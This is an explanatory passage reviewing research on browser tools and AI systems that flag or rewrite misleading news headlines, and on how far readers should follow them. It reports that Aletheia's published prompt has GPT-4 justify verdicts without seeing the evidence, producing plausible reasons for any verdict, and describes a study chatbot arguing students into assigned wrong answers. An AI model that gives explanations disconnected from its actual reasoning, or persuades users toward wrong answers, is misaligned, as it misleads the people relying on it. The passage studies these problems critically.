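Following a tool that sometimes makes mistakes can still be sensible. Suppose a reader judges 100 headlines, half of them false, and gets 70 right without help. If a tool gets 85 right, and its errors are independent of the reader's, the reader would do better by always following the tool than by judging alone.

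| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Reader wrong | 25.5 | 4.5 |

The reader and the tool disagree on 36 headlines, and the tool is right about 25.5 of those, or 71%. So the reader can expect the tool to be right 85% of the time overall, but only 71% of the time when they disagree.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for what happens next. If p is the reader's accuracy and q the tool's, the reader's accuracy with the tool is

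pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

Here h is the share of correct verdicts that the reader adopts after disagreeing at first, and f is the share of wrong ones. The formula assumes that readers never change their minds when the tool agrees with them. It gives these results for four kinds of reader:

| Reader | h | f | Headlines judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Behaves like the average person in Berger and colleagues' data | 0.34 | 0.20 | 77 |
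| Always follows the tool | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 95.5 |

The average person's figures come from ten sets of data on decisions made with AI advice, including medical diagnoses, deepfake videos and the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. People tended to stick to their first judgement. When the advice contradicted them, they rejected 80% of it when it was wrong, but also 66% of it when it was correct. In this example, they would do better to follow the tool blindly, because they rejected wrong verdicts only 1.2 times as often as correct ones, and beating blind following takes a ratio of more than 2.4 (25.5 divided by 10.5).

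Readers can follow a good tool too little as well as too much. Following its verdicts helps if the tool is more accurate than the reader on the headlines in question, and its overall accuracy may not show whether it is.

Suppose 20 of the 100 headlines are about health. The tool is correct on only 8 of those but on 77 of the other 80, so it gets 85 right overall. The reader is right 70% of the time on every topic.

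| Reader | Health headlines (20) | Other headlines (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Always follows the tool | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| Follows the tool except on health | 14 | 77 | 91 |

A reader who always follows the tool still judges more headlines correctly overall, but judges health news much less accurately. Someone who reads mostly about health would do worse overall. If 60 of their 100 headlines were about health, following the tool would give them 62.5 correct judgements instead of 70. Following the tool lowers overall accuracy once more than about 47 headlines in 100 are about health. The tool's advertised accuracy would be 85% for both readers.

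AI tools' errors are often clustered. ChatGPT 3.5's mistakes were mostly about true headlines, and one of the newer networks for detecting incongruent headlines had trouble with medicine, law and accounting. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check data-heavy articles, included a claim that nobody could verify. The AI checker never identified it as unverifiable, and it used that verdict only once in the 79 cases compared.

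Readers who all follow the same tool make the same mistakes. If 1,000 readers judge a headline independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, about 300 will get it wrong and the other 700 can correct them. If they all follow a tool that is right about 85 of every 100 headlines, they will all be wrong about the other 15, with no one in the group to correct them.

Whether following a tool helps also depends on how many headlines are false. If only one headline in 100 is false, a reader who believes everything judges more headlines correctly than one who always follows a tool that is right 85% of the time. But few readers believe everything, and the many who doubt true news might benefit from a chatbot that confirms true headlines, as participants did in the study by He and colleagues.

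### Can readers learn when to ignore a tool?

Readers might learn from experience which verdicts to ignore, but only if they find out when the tool was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with questions on science, logic and probability. In the first, 123 students discussed five questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

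On the fifth question, the chatbot argued against every student's first answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong on all four. The wrong answers made students more careful, but most still gave in. The researchers had chosen a question each student was unsure about, which made the students easier to persuade.

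People didn't adjust their trust when they didn't learn the correct answers. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. These experiments didn't involve news, and the chatbot, unlike a badge beside a headline, was trying to persuade people. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the chatbot's answer. An extension that only displays a verdict may therefore cause less over-trust than one that readers can talk to.

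News readers seldom learn whether a verdict was right. BaitWatcher scores the mismatch between a headline and its article, so readers who ignore a warning and open the article can check the score against the text. But readers usually can't tell from an article alone whether its claim is true. Someone who skips a story because a tool wrongly called it inaccurate will probably never find out.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, one of the 22 participants stopped using the AI checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict, which was probably an overreaction if the checker was usually right. Thirteen of the 22 let the AI make a first assessment and kept the final decision for themselves, but this meant they saw the AI's view before settling on their own.

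Explanations meant to reduce overreliance can make people rely on a tool even more, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who read an AI's explanations were worse at spotting its errors.

Berger and colleagues suggest having one person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

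In the example where the reader is right 70% of the time and the tool 85%, the method would get 84.7 headlines right, almost the same as always following the tool. But it would get about 13 of the 20 health headlines right instead of 8, because the tool could no longer overrule the reader on health, its weakest topic. These figures again assume that the reader's errors are independent of the tool's. In the real data, people and AI tended to be wrong about the same cases, and the second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time.

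A browser extension could use part of this method by asking readers for their own opinion before it shows a verdict. Few people would answer for every headline on a front page, so the extension might ask only about articles the reader is about to share. For 36 of every 100 headlines in the example, the extension would also need a second reader, who would have to judge them before seeing the AI's verdict.

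## Trustnet and reader-written headlines: warnings from other readers

Trustnet, a Chrome extension from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warns readers using the judgments of people they trust instead of those of a company or a chatbot. Users mark web pages as accurate or inaccurate, and each user sees only the marks of people they have chosen. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) describes how it works and reports a two-week trial. Jahanbakhsh and Karger had earlier helped build Reheadline, an extension that lets readers replace a headline with a better one. Neither extension's trial shows whether the tool changes what people click on.

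### How a mark gets from one reader to another

Suppose Ana reads an article about a miracle battery and notices that its only source is an anonymous Twitter account. She clicks the extension's button to open a side panel, where she marks the article as inaccurate and types her reason. MIT EECS's *New tool empowers users to fight online misinformation* explains that she could instead question its accuracy without giving a verdict. Trustnet stores her verdict with the article's web address, so the method also works for videos and tweets.

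Ben has told Trustnet that he trusts Ana, and the extension keeps this private. When he opens a news site's front page, Trustnet checks its links, puts a red X beside the article Ana marked as inaccurate and fades the link. Links that his sources consider accurate get a tick, and links that someone has asked about get a question mark. Jahanbakhsh and Karger chose to fade the links because seeing a headline even once can make it seem more accurate later.

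If Ben opens the article anyway, a red panel appears with Ana's reason. The X on the front page shows only her verdict, so Ben may click to find out what she objected to, as some BaitWatcher users did.

If Ben has assessed the page, his assessment decides the colour. Otherwise the people he trusts decide, and if none of them has assessed it, the people he merely follows do. The panel is green or red if the people deciding all agree, and orange if even one disagrees. Jahanbakhsh and Karger considered blending the colours in proportion to the votes, but then a single dissenting vote would not have been visible.

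The drawback is that orange, which marks disagreement, becomes common as more people take part. If each person is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, two people disagree on about a quarter of articles, five on 56% and ten on 80%. A reader also can't tell from the colour whether their sources split nine to one or five to five.

Trustnet also has practical limits. Many sites disguise their links, so the extension has to trace each one to its destination. It first sends the links on the page to its server, which may already have their destinations on record. This could let the operator learn which pages a user is viewing, though users can list sites where they don't want the extension to run. Facebook hides the address of a post until the reader points at it, so no mark can appear before then. The extension doesn't work on phones.

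### Two weeks with 32 users

Jahanbakhsh and Karger recruited 32 people, with a median age of 26, and asked them to assess two items a day and look at a shared feed of each other's posts. They also asked people to suggest friends who might join, but failed to recruit any of those friends. They set everyone to follow everyone else by default so that participants would see each other's assessments. Most of the "trusted sources" were therefore probably strangers, and the trial couldn't test whether people pay more attention to a warning from someone they know.

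Participants made 641 assessments, about 20 each, and asked 39 questions. Two assessments a day would have come to 28 each. They assessed stories from the BBC and a Milwaukee television station, pages from Infowars and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, YouTube videos about the Johnny Depp and Amber Heard trial, and e-mail. Fact-checkers could never cover all of this, which is one of the best arguments for the approach. But most of it came from known publishers. In 588 of the 641 cases, at least one of three organisations that rate media bias had rated the source.

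The researchers divided the participants' comments into 732 points, of which 528 gave a reason for the verdict. Among the reasons that earlier studies hadn't listed, the most common were whether the article kept facts apart from opinion (116), whether it cited credible sources (93) and whether it gave the right amount of detail (71). Whether a claim could be verified came up only 19 times.

These are sensible things to look for, but they mostly show how carefully someone wrote an article, and a careful article can still be wrong. Some reasons were plainly partisan. One participant dismissed a study because an LGBTQ rights group had carried it out. The paper doesn't compare the assessments with fact-checkers' verdicts, so it doesn't show how often participants were right.

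Participants found it hardest to assess articles that gave no obvious cause for doubt and articles on subjects that needed background knowledge, such as medicine. Some worried about their own bias. When asked why they might avoid such a tool, eight participants mentioned the time it takes and nine mentioned abuse, such as biased assessors or coordinated attacks on an author.

Jahanbakhsh and Karger found no significant evidence of a bias toward calling articles accurate when the source matched the reader's politics, but their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large one. The estimated odds of calling an article accurate were about 1.6 times as high when the source matched, with a 95% confidence interval from about a third as high to more than seven times as high.

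Participants were lukewarm about the tool. On average, they rated how useful it would be if many people adopted it at 2.57 out of 5, so the trial's small number of users can't fully explain the low score. They rated seeing assessments directly on the page at 2.84. Eleven said they enjoyed learning how other people judged the news. Some liked the fading, but others objected to it or called it a form of censorship.

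Trustnet is built on personal trust, but when 25 people completed a follow-up survey about whose assessments they wanted, no more than two mentioned friends or family for any subject. For health news, 17 wanted to hear from medical professionals. Trustnet could show specialists' assessments just as easily, but the specialists would have to join and assess the news, probably without pay.

### Readers who rewrite the headline

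*Our Browser Extension Lets Readers Change the Headlines on News Articles* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Reheadline, an extension that puts an edit button beside the headline of any article the user opens. People who follow a user who rewrites a headline see the new version wherever the old one appears, with the original crossed out in smaller type beside it. If several people have rewritten the same headline, the extension chooses one, partly by counting endorsements.

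Reheadline finds headlines by their text, not their links, so a rewritten headline also appears on other sites that carry the same news agency story. Trustnet would presumably treat those copies as separate pages. Reheadline sends the server scrambled codes for fragments of the page's text, which reveals less about what someone is reading than sending the links would, but the server can still recognise any headline that somebody has already rewritten.

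In August 2021, 27 people completed a one-week trial and each received a $30 gift card. They wrote 631 headlines, many more than the researchers had asked for. The researchers sorted the changes into categories, and one headline could contain several changes.

| Change to the headline | Number |
|---|---|
| Added detail or context | 244 |
| Edited the wording or style | 210 |
| Added sensationalism, bias or opinion | 67 |
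| Revealed something the headline had held back | 52 |
| Toned down sensationalism or bias | 36 |
| Made the topic clear | 24 |
| Corrected a deceptive impression | 15 |
| Corrected a mismatch with the article | 2 |

Many of the headline changes were useful. The Associated Press asked in a headline whether COVID-19 vaccines affect the chances of pregnancy, and a participant replaced the question with the answer, which was no. But participants added sensationalism, bias or opinion 67 times, and removed them or corrected an error 53 times. One participant changed a Politico headline about Donald Trump's border wall to "Grifter greenlighted sweetheart deals for contractor buddies".

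Only two changes corrected a headline that didn't match its article, the problem BaitWatcher was built to detect. Participants mostly read well-known outlets such as CNN, where such headlines may be rare. They may also have missed some. They spent a median of just over two minutes on an article before rewriting its headline, and the quickest took less than eight seconds. One said they sometimes saw only the first paragraph or so because they had run out of free articles.

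Some participants thought most of each other's headlines conveyed the article's point better than the originals, while others complained of bias, spelling mistakes and rewrites that changed nothing important. Several stopped following people whose headlines they disliked. One was drawn to users with similar political views and looked up the other headlines they had rewritten.

### Rewrites against the work of professional editors

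Jahanbakhsh and colleagues then showed 312 other people pairs of headlines, one original and one rewritten. Across 3,381 comparisons, people preferred the original 52% of the time and the rewrite 31% of the time, and liked neither 17% of the time. That is a respectable result for amateurs, but replacing every headline with its rewrite would have displeased more readers than it pleased.

Readers' choices depended on what the rewrite changed. The researchers scored each choice 0 for the original, 0.5 for neither and 1 for the rewrite. In their model, a rewrite with none of the changes in the table scored 0.31. Correcting a deceptive impression added 0.17, and revealing withheld information added 0.15. Adding bias subtracted 0.08, although that could be chance. A rewrite that only corrected a deceptive impression would therefore score about 0.48, meaning readers would choose it about as often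 as the deceptive original.

People chose the headline they would rather see, which isn't always the more accurate one. One participant chose an emotional headline about COVID-19 because it might persuade more people to get vaccinated.

The researchers also planned to test whether rewritten headlines changed how often people opened articles. When a user first came across a rewritten headline, the server hid the rewrite with a probability of 20%. But participants came across too few rewritten headlines in ordinary browsing to allow a comparison. In a survey after the trial, they said that rewrites sometimes made them want to read an article and sometimes told them all they wanted to know, so they didn't need to open it.

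### Three ways to repair a headline

*When News Headlines Go Wrong*, a University of Maryland dissertation (Rony, 2025), gives better evidence on the effects of carefully repairing a headline. Rony first interviewed 12 journalists, some of them still students, and 12 regular news readers. Journalists tended to say that readers should be sceptical, while readers thought they should be able to rely on a headline. Journalists also described pressure to attract clicks and to include words that search engines favour.

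Despite this disagreement, both groups corrected misleading headlines in much the same ways. They restored missing context, removed emotional wording, or added a sign of uncertainty. Rony tested each repair on three headlines about subjects such as health and technology:

- **Context:** "Sleeping with the light on" became sleeping with "moderate light" on.
- **Emotional wording:** a headline about lab-grown meat lost its opening words, "Bloody secret revealed".
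- **Uncertainty:** a headline about a radio signal from an alien planet gained the words "pending confirmation".

The experiment had 399 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each saw either the misleading or the repaired versions of three headlines, without the articles. The table shows each group's average, with the misleading version first. Interest and credibility scores are centred on zero, and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

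| Repair | Interest in the story | Credibility | Questions answered correctly, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring context | −0.10 → −0.11 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.88 → 1.97 |
| Removing emotional wording | 0.09 → 0.10 | −1.17 → 0.28 | 0.81 → 1.82 |
| Adding uncertainty | −0.14 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 2.03 |

Removing emotional wording made headlines much more credible. The other two repairs did not reliably change credibility, perhaps because readers can notice emotional wording in a headline but not missing information.

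All three repairs improved understanding by a little over one question out of three. (Rony says in the discussion that adding uncertainty gained more than two points, but the averages show 1.25.) The gain is less impressive than it looks, because Rony wrote the questions to separate people who had read the repaired version from people who had read the misleading one. Someone who has just read "pending confirmation" will know that the finding is unconfirmed. Rony also reworded three pairs of headlines after they fell short of the intended results in a small pretest.

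None of the repairs detectably reduced interest, which should encourage editors who fear that sober headlines lose readers. This fits the earlier experiment in which clickbait drew no more clicks than plain headlines. But each group had only 62 to 70 people, and the results for emotional wording are compatible with a drop in interest of about a third of a standard deviation.

Participants also chose which of four headlines they would click on, and again the repairs made no reliable difference. But Rony matched the other three headlines to the type of headline under test, so participants presumably compared a repaired headline with similarly calm ones. On a real front page, it would appear beside more sensational headlines.

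### Repairing or warning

A good rewritten headline gives readers the information they were missing, so they don't have to interpret a score or open the article to find out what the problem was. With only a warning, they know that something is wrong but not what. An unnecessary rewrite also does less harm than a false alarm, because it usually still leaves readers with an adequate headline, while a false alarm may turn them away from a sound article.

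A badly rewritten headline can do more damage than a mistaken warning, because it replaces an accurate claim with a misleading one. Google's AI headlines did this to Ars Technica's story about the Steam Machine. Reheadline reduces the risk by leaving the original headline visible. ClickGuard, by Michaluk and colleagues, doesn't replace the headline. It adds a short machine-written summary only after the reader opens the article, which is too late for people who read only headlines.

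Rewriting a headline also can't fix a false article. A faithful headline for the story about garlic and COVID-19 would repeat the false claim. Reheadline's users handled such cases inconsistently. One refused to rewrite headlines from sites that publish falsehoods because doing so might send them visitors, while others used the headline to argue with an opinion piece. Trustnet is better suited to false articles because its users judge the article itself.

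### Few marked pages and shared mistakes

Both extensions let readers choose whose assessments they see, which answers the objection that one company shouldn't grade the press. They also need no cooperation from publishers or platforms. Fake accounts have little influence because their assessments affect only the people who follow them. An attacker could still gain followers with honest assessments and then mislead them.

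The main weakness is coverage. Suppose the sites Ben visits publish 1,000 articles a day, and he trusts ten people who each assess two of those articles a day. At most 20 articles, or 2%, will carry a mark. The people he trusts probably read some of the same stories as he does, so he may see marks slightly more than 2% of the time. But few people have installed the extension. Chromeboard's *Trustnet*, a third-party copy of its store listing, shows 124 users.

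Sparse marks probably do less than fact-checkers' labels to make unmarked headlines look true, since Ben knows his ten friends haven't read everything. But a tool that marks only 2% of headlines is easy to forget.

Jahanbakhsh and Karger suggest two ways to increase coverage. Trustnet could include people trusted by the people Ben trusts. If each of his ten friends trusted ten others, up to 110 people could assess as many as 220 of the 1,000 articles, but Ben would have chosen only ten of those people. Alternatively, an AI model could learn how his friends judge articles and predict their verdicts on the rest. That would cover nearly all the articles, but it would also bring back the false alarms of automatic detectors.

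The other weakness is that friends may be wrong about the same things. Suppose three of Ben's friends assess the same articles, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 62% of articles and are wrong on only about one in 180 of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every article and are wrong on 15% of them. Ben would then never see an orange panel, and he would trust the unanimous verdicts more than he should. Real friends fall somewhere in between, and their mistakes probably overlap most on politics, where they tend to share opinions and sources.

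Jahanbakhsh and Karger reply that people have always relied on those they trust for things they can't check themselves, and that people accept corrections more readily from friends than from strangers. This is good reason to expect a friend's warning to be persuasive, even when the friend is mistaken. Trustnet tells users when somebody outside their circle has assessed a page. It could also recommend people who usually agree with a user but disagree about the article they are reading.

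## Aletheia and a news-reading dashboard: tools that explain their judgement

Trustnet can show a friend's reason for a warning only if the friend has read the article and typed one in. Other tools generate their own explanations. BaitWatcher's curious readers wanted this kind of explanation when they opened flagged articles. Aletheia, a Chrome extension, searches the web for evidence about a claim and explains its verdict. A dashboard from the University of Delaware highlights words in an article and explains why they might mislead. People like such explanations, but there is much less evidence that the explanations help them judge news better.

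### How Aletheia checks a claim

Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) designed Aletheia, described in *Verify as You Go*, to check one statement at a time. The reader clicks the extension's icon and enters the statement, for example that garlic cures COVID-19.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, first reduces the text to a single key claim and writes a Google query to check it. Aletheia collects the top ten search results and drops any from a list of 1,044 unreliable sites. GPT-4 then classifies each remaining result separately as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and gives a reason and a confidence figure. Another call to GPT-4 combines these judgements into one verdict, "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with an overall confidence between 0 and 100.

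If the verdict is "not enough information" or the confidence is below 50, Aletheia writes a new query and starts again. After three rounds it returns its latest verdict, even if its confidence is still low. The garlic claim would probably need only one round, because many health sites contradict it. A claim about a council meeting that ended an hour ago might go through all three rounds without a clear answer.

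The whole process takes 8 to 17 seconds, during which readers can keep browsing. Sallami and Aïmeur consider the delay justified by the accuracy, but it makes checking a whole front page impractical. A single claim can need about 40 calls to GPT-4 (up to 13 in each round, plus one for the explanation), so 30 headlines could need 1,200. Aletheia therefore checks claims on request and doesn't warn readers before they click.

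### Scores with and without a web search

Sallami and Aïmeur tested Aletheia on two collections of political claims, PolitiFact (744 claims) and LIAR (12,807). They also tested several rival systems and versions of Aletheia with parts removed. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | PolitiFact, real claims | PolitiFact, fake claims | LIAR, real claims | LIAR, fake claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
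| Aletheia without repeat searches | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Aletheia with the older GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Aletheia without any web search | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| STEEL (the best rival, which also searches the web) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Without the web search, Aletheia did little better than chance. Searching again when the first search was inconclusive added 4 to 12 points.

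The test may have been easier than real use. Both collections take their labels from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so a Google search for one of these claims could easily return PolitiFact's own verdict. Sallami and Aïmeur mention no step that removes such pages. Finding an existing fact-check is useful to a reader, but the scores may not hold for new claims that nobody has checked. ChatGPT 3.5 had trouble with such claims in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

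Some of the LIAR figures also contradict each other. Aletheia reportedly caught 87% of the 3,555 fake claims in LIAR, so it can have called at most about 460 of them real. But its reported precision of 0.83 on real claims implies it called about 1,650 fake claims real. The PolitiFact figures have only small inconsistencies, so they are safer to rely on.

On PolitiFact, Aletheia caught 83% of fake claims and wrongly rejected at most 14% of real ones. If half the claims that readers enter are false, about 86% of its "fake" verdicts would be correct. If an extension applied the same method to every headline on a news portal, and 1% of them were false, only about 6% of its "fake" verdicts would be correct. Checking on request makes the verdicts more reliable because readers mostly enter claims they already doubt. As with BaitWatcher, though, readers won't check a misleading headline that looks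 ordinary, such as the one about the council closing its last public pool.

The GPT-3.5 version might be better than the GPT-4 version for automatic warnings. Sallami and Aïmeur treat its results as a failure because it caught only 59% of PolitiFact's fake claims, but it wrongly labelled only about 1% of the real ones as fake. If 1% of claims were fake, about 37% of its warnings would be correct, roughly six times the share for the GPT-4 version.

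### Explanations written without the evidence

Aletheia's explanations may not describe how it reached its verdicts. Sallami and Aïmeur call the explanations evidence-based, and in their outline of the algorithm, the search results are an input to the step that writes the explanations. But in the prompt they publish for that step, they give GPT-4 only the claim, the verdict and the confidence figure, and tell it to rely "solely" on these.

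If the extension uses those instructions, GPT-4 writes the explanation without the search results and produces plausible reasons for whatever verdict it receives. If Aletheia wrongly labelled the garlic claim real, GPT-4 would be instructed to explain why garlic works. A reader who checked the explanation for signs of a mistake might find a fluent argument with no obvious errors.

This would be easy to fix, because Aletheia already has a reason for each search result. It could show readers the two or three results that decided the verdict.

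### What 250 people thought of Aletheia

The user study had 250 participants, some from Sallami and Aïmeur's research group and the rest from two websites where people exchange survey answers. Nearly nine in ten were under 35. They watched a video that explained Aletheia and then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Participants gave average ratings of 4.00 to the claim checker, 3.98 to a forum where readers can discuss suspicious claims, and 3.99 to a feed of recent fact-checks. Aletheia scored 83.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The study had no control group and didn't test whether the tool helped people judge news better.

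Some of the ratings must have been guesses. Sallami and Aïmeur describe no stage in which participants used Aletheia themselves, yet participants gave a rating of 3.96 to the statement that they found other users' discussions helpful and 3.99 to the statement that the feed encouraged them to check news more often.

All 12 statements about the three features averaged between 3.95 and 4.10. A claim checker, a forum and a news feed are so different that people who had used them would probably have liked some more than others, so the ratings seem to reflect goodwill towards the idea. The highest-rated statement, at 4.10, was that the explanations help readers understand why a story was flagged. In written comments, some participants worried that bots or hostile users would take over the forum.

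### The Delaware dashboard

Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, tested a Chrome extension that places a dashboard at the top of a news article. The dashboard appears once the article is open, so it can't affect the decision to click. It shows how long the reader has spent on the article, the publisher's political leaning according to the rating site AllSides, and whether the article's tone is positive or negative. A chart adds up the leanings of the articles read so far.

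The extension also shows pop-up messages and highlights words in the text. If the reader points at "notorious", for example, a box explains that the word is opinionated and may cast the person in a negative light. The box for "theory" explains that the passage may be conjecture. The boxes also link to fact-checking sites.

Two researchers read the articles beforehand and chose the words to highlight, and a third checked their choices. The extension displayed a spinning symbol to suggest that it was analysing the page, but it only showed what the researchers had prepared. The study therefore tested how readers respond to careful, handmade explanations. A program that had to write its own would probably do worse.

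The experiment was run in a laboratory in 2023 with 100 people, whose median age was 22.5. Only five were Republicans. Khatiwada and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They randomly assigned 50 people to use the dashboard and 50 to read the same six articles without it. After each article, participants rated its credibility and said whether they felt inclined to check it. The researchers also interviewed 56 participants, 28 from each group.

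They describe their findings as "indicative patterns" rather than proof of cause and effect. They measured judgement, confidence and searching, and the evidence is quite different for each.

### Credibility ratings when only false articles carry marks

The dashboard group rated the three false articles 2.68 out of 5 for credibility, against 2.95 in the control group. Average ratings for true articles were almost the same, at 3.16 with the dashboard and about 3.19 without it. The gap between true and false articles was therefore about 0.48 with the dashboard and 0.24 without it. Khatiwada and colleagues report no direct test of whether this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

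The apparent doubling of discernment is hard to interpret because the pop-ups and highlights appeared only on the articles that Khatiwada and colleagues had classified as false. Participants could have given the same ratings by trusting any page without marks. One participant noticed the problem and suggested that leaving some articles unhighlighted would imply that they were "probably reliable". The experiment could not separate this implied truth effect from better judgement.

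The classification is also doubtful. The "false" articles include an accurate CBS News report that a substance found in the White House had been confirmed to be cocaine. The "true" ones include a joke article from the Free Beacon, supposedly written by a bot. If the marks persuaded readers to trust the CBS report less, their judgement became less accurate, but this counts as an improvement in the results.

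Khatiwada and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool improved people's ability to identify false information. But later in the paper they say that they had no objective test of accuracy, and that the changes should be treated as changes in perceived ability.

### Confidence rose in both groups

Before and after the session, participants rated their confidence in four skills from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

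| Skill | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an article's credibility and accuracy | 3.84 → 4.04 | 3.90 → 4.16 |
| Picking out the claims in an article | 3.78 → 3.94 | 3.88 → 4.12 |
| Noticing bias and inflammatory language | 4.08 → 4.26 | 4.26 → 4.26 |
| Judging the quality of the sources | 3.64 → 3.88 | 3.60 → 3.92 |
| Average change | +0.20 | +0.21 |

Confidence rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Reading six articles and answering questions about them seems to have made people about 0.2 points more confident, with or without a dashboard. Khatiwada and colleagues concluded that the tool had raised confidence because three of the four increases were statistically significant in the dashboard group and none were in the control group. But they tested each group separately, and the tool's effect is the difference between the two groups' increases.

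The dashboard group improved in every skill except noticing bias and inflammatory language, which the highlights were designed to teach. The group had started out more confident in that skill, so it had less room to improve.

### More searching

There is better evidence that the dashboard changed behaviour, because Khatiwada and colleagues recorded what people did. The dashboard group averaged 4.8 minutes on each article, compared with 4.1 in the control group, and scrolled and clicked more.

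Video recordings show how readers spent some of that extra time. With the dashboard, they made 54 Google searches about the articles, opened 58 new tabs to check facts, and tried 28 times to find out about the publisher. Without it, the counts were 37, 30 and 9. These counts come from 92 usable recordings, without significance tests, but the differences are fairly large and all in the same direction.

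When asked, the dashboard group was also more inclined to check the false articles. The published percentages correspond to 62 of 150 answers in favour of checking, compared with 49 of 150 in the control group. Another 13 answers accepted a false article as it stood, compared with 29 in the control group. The groups didn't differ reliably for true articles.

A warning that makes readers look for other sources is arguably better than one that only tells them what to think, because other sources can expose the warning's mistakes. But participants knew the researchers were recording their screens, and one researcher stayed in the room. They had also come to the laboratory to read news, whereas someone at home may not want to spend almost five minutes on one article. Use of the dashboard declined even within the session.

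In the interviews, 19 of 28 dashboard users said the tool had made them engage more with the articles, and 14 clearly wanted to use it in future. Five worried that it had made them more sceptical of all news, not just false news. That would be a serious side effect, because people already readily doubt true stories.

### Do explanations improve judgement?

An explanation can describe how a labelling system works in general, or why it labelled a particular item. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) tested the general kind in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* They showed 1,473 Americans 20 headlines, half of them false, and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw no labels. A second saw warnings on all the false headlines, supposedly from a system that combined AI with ordinary people's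 ratings. A third saw the same warnings with a fixed explanation of how the system worked.

Without labels, people rated their willingness to share true headlines 0.27 points higher than false ones. Plain labels widened this gap by 0.14 points, and labels with explanations widened it by 0.22. The explanations may have helped, but the researchers estimated about an 11% chance that they added nothing or did harm, and concluded that only a larger study could settle the question.

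The explanations didn't raise people's trust in the labels. As in most of the survey experiments, every label was correct, so the study can't show whether an explanation helps people reject a wrong one. Participants who had seen plain labels were also more likely to misremember them as having explanations than to report them correctly.

In an online experiment, Mena (2025), in *Reducing Misinformation Credibility*, found that explanations can make warning labels more effective against misinformation that seems credible in itself. People also found explained labels more informative and were better at remembering which fact-checker had issued them. Remembering the fact-checker is useful for readers using a browser extension, because they can decide later whether they trust it.

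*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ordinary people given written explanations of an AI's decisions spotted untrustworthy articles as accurately as professional journalists. In another, people judged news and social media posts more accurately with written explanations than with graphical ones.

*Show me the evidence* ran a harder test, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, with the AI's verdict and its stated certainty. The AI was right about half of them. Participants could accept the verdict or ask for more research, and they could open two evidence documents with a click. One group saw no real explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons why the AI was more or less certain.

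| Explanation | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Opened all the evidence | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% | 3.80 |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but neither reliably changed whether they accepted correct or wrong verdicts. Fewer people opened both documents when they had an explanation, apparently because it served as a summary.

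The researchers point out that the explanations didn't increase over-trust either, unlike in some earlier studies, and they attribute this to the evidence being one click away. When AI systems link to outside sources, only 10 to 28% of people follow the links. So an extension would probably do better to show the relevant passage than to link to it. Some participants were also naive about evidence, finding documents more credible simply because they contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the sources.

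### Do readers learn to judge for themselves?

Sallami and Aïmeur infer from participants' comments that Aletheia could teach people to judge news independently. Two MIT Media Lab studies tested this idea with a chatbot, and neither supports it.

*Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit of talking to an AI lasts. Eighty people judged pairs of news headlines and images, then discussed them with the AI. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, but it was back at 60% when they judged new pairs without the AI.

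In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people who used a chatbot over a month. The chatbot searched the web and argued from what it found, for up to nine rounds per item. It raised participants' accuracy by 21% during the sessions. But when they judged new items alone straight after using it, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

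It is safer to conclude from the decline that explanations did little to help people judge new headlines than that people had come to depend on the chatbot. Rani and colleagues favor the second interpretation and may be right, but unaided accuracy before each session's discussion did not change significantly. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so nobody knows how people would have done after a month of practice without it. Participants also judged only four new items alone after each discussion.

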